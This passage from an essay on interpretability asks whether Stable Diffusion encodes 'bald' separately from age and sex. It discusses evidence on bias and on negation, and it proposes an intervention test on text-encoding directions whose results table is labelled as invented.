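The image columns give the similarity according to CLIP's image encoder. The neutral prompts were closer to the masculine ones in every comparison, including those that used several other measures of image similarity. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text encoding and persists through generation.

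The figures are better evidence that the bias exists than of where it comes from. Between versions 1.4 and 2.0, the gap in the text encodings shrank from 0.022 to 0.002, while the gap in the images grew from 0.014 to 0.020. The two versions use different text encoders, so their similarity scores may not be on the same scale. Even so, the size of the text gap doesn't predict the size of the image gap. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the text encoding and see whether the images changed with it.

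Wu and colleagues also found that objects the prompt didn't mention appeared at different rates for men and women. For example, changing "man" to "woman" could change the musical instrument someone was playing. If "bald" makes a person more likely to be male, it could indirectly change the objects around him. A researcher who compared "a bald person" with "a person" would then attribute those changes to baldness. Comparing "a bald man" with "a man", or "a bald woman" with "a woman", largely avoids this problem.

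None of this work measures how "bald" affects apparent age in Stable Diffusion. Chefer and colleagues found that "nerdy" affected a professor's baldness, but this shows only that hair can change along with other properties.

### Asking for no hair

"Without hair" should mean much the same as "bald", but it poses a different problem for the model because it names the thing that should be missing. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP and similar models could match images with descriptions that included words such as "no" or "not". The models often did no better than chance.

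That result makes failures likely in image generators that use CLIP, though it doesn't measure how often "a man without hair" produces a man with hair. The left-to-right rule adds a difficulty, because CLIP's encoding of "man" is the same in "a man with hair" and "a man without hair". Only the encodings from "with" or "without" onwards can indicate to the denoising network whether to draw hair, and one of them is the encoding of "hair" itself. In "a bald man", the encoding of "man" can include the baldness because "bald" comes first.

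Comparing "bald" with "without hair" would help to separate the word from the property it names. If the directions for both phrases in the encoding produced the same bare scalp, that would suggest a shared representation of hairlessness. If only "bald" worked, the model might have learned to link the word to a type of photograph, or it might represent hairlessness well but fail to process "without" correctly.

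### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It examines the claim that Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents "bald" as a hairless scalp, separately from age and sex. Before anyone sees the pictures, researchers need to write down a prediction based on the claim that could turn out to be false.

Researchers would first calculate a direction for "bald". Adding a word to a prompt moves every later word by one position, so they should compare "a photo of a bald man" with prompts of the same length, such as "a photo of a tall man". With $n$ pairs of prompts and several neutral adjectives, the direction at each position is

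$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{bald}}-h_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the contextual encoding. They should calculate it at every position from the adjective onwards, including the end marker and the padding, since "bald" could act through any of them. They would calculate directions for "shaven", "old" and "hairless" in the same way. "Shaven" describes hair loss by choice and needn't imply age, although the model might remove a beard instead. "Hairless" is close to the literal meaning, but may be more common in captions about cats.

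The main intervention adds the "bald" direction to the encoding of "a photo of a tall man" and generates 100 images from fixed seeds. The same seeds are used to generate images from the unchanged prompt and with random directions of equal length added instead. The reverse intervention subtracts the "bald" direction from the encoding of "a photo of a bald man", which should give the man hair.

One could predict that at least 60 of the 100 men will lose their hair. With 100 seeds, a result of 60 has a margin of error of about 10 either way. Apparent age should change by no more than three years on average, the limit *VIBE* applies to single edits, and no more than five people should change apparent sex. The background should change no more than it does with random directions.

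People who don't know which change produced an image should judge the hair and set aside pictures with hats. An age estimator can measure apparent age. A program can measure changes in the background by comparing the areas outside the person's outline in each picture.

A further step tests whether the "bald" direction depends on age. It removes the part of the direction that points the same way as "old" and stretches the remainder to the original length:

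$$d'=\frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}\,d_\perp,\qquad d_\perp=d-(d\cdot\hat o)\,\hat o$$

Here $\hat o$ is the "old" direction with its length set to one. If $d$ is (4, 3) and $\hat o$ is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 3) and the stretched version is (0, 5). Without the stretching, the edit could fail only because it was smaller. The same calculation can remove the part shared with "hairless" or "shaven". If "bald" means a hairless scalp, removing the "hairless" part should weaken the edit more than removing the "old" part.

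These invented results show how the claim could fail:

| Prompt | Direction added | Hairless, of 100 | Average apparent age | Apparent men, of 100 | Background change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a tall man | None | 4 | 36 | 100 | – |
| A photo of a tall man | Random | 6 | 37 | 99 | 0.18 |
| A photo of a tall man | "bald" | 71 | 58 | 100 | 0.18 |
| A photo of a tall man | "old" | 33 | 67 | 100 | 0.22 |
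| A photo of a tall man | "bald" without its "old" part | 19 | 39 | 100 | 0.17 |
| A photo of a tall man | "bald" without its "hairless" part | 52 | 57 | 100 | 0.19 |
| A photo of a tall woman | None | 0 | 33 | 1 | – |
| A photo of a tall woman | "bald" | 22 | 51 | 64 | 0.31 |

A paper could illustrate the third row with two pictures of the same tall man in the same room, with hair in one and a smooth scalp in the other. The pictures would be genuine, and the 71% success rate would be far above the 6% for random directions. An attention map might also highlight his scalp.

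The claim would still be false, because the direction in this invented model mostly turns people into older men, many of whom are bald. The men look 22 years older on average. Removing the part of the direction shared with "old" takes away most of the edit's effect, while removing the "hairless" part weakens it much less. With the woman's prompt, the direction produces more people who look like men than people without hair.

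That outcome wouldn't prove that "bald" means "old man" to the model. The "old" direction also removes some men's hair, so subtracting it could take away information about baldness. The researchers could repeat the subtraction with an "old" direction calculated from prompts about women or children's toys, where age rarely involves baldness. They would also have to check that the large changes hadn't produced an encoding unlike any the denoising network had received before.

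If the claim passed, the next test would use the same direction on prompts that weren't used to calculate it. "A bald woman reading on a train" and "a bald doll on a shelf" would test whether the direction captures hairlessness itself, separately from men and portraits. "Bald eagle" needs a separate prediction because the correct picture has feathers on the head.

The researchers should then repeat the test on another version of Stable Diffusion. They should keep the same prediction and limits, because choosing new limits after seeing the first results would make the test much easier to pass. If the new version has a different text encoder, they would need to calculate a new direction.

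The plan also works for other explanations. Someone who had found attention heads for baldness could reverse those heads and compare the result with that of reversing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

### What "understands" could mean

People who say that a model understands "bald" may mean only that it draws bald people when asked. Researchers can test this by generating pictures from many seeds and counting the failures, without knowing anything about the model's internal activity. Bertram's portraits suggest that Stable Diffusion can draw a young man in a black T-shirt as bald when asked. A perfect score on this test would be compatible with almost any account of how the model works.

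A stronger meaning is that the model can apply the word to new cases. For testing this, the choice of prompts matters more than their number. Bertram also asked for "a young bald frog", but frogs have no hair, so a correct picture doesn't show that the word had any effect. A bald woman or a bald doll is a better test. El Harzli and colleagues succeeded with blond hair in new combinations, which is encouraging evidence about hair colour, but removing hair could be harder than recolouring it.

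The most demanding meaning is that the model separates baldness from the properties that usually accompany it. Only this meaning requires evidence about age, sex and background as well as hair. A model could draw every bald person correctly and still fail, for example if it always made them older. Interventions are useful here because, unlike a correct picture of a typical bald man, they can show whether one property changes without the others.

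None of these tests fully suits probes. A probe could detect baldness in an encoding that the denoising network doesn't use. A simple probe might also miss baldness that the model draws correctly on men, women and dolls, because the model stores it differently for each.
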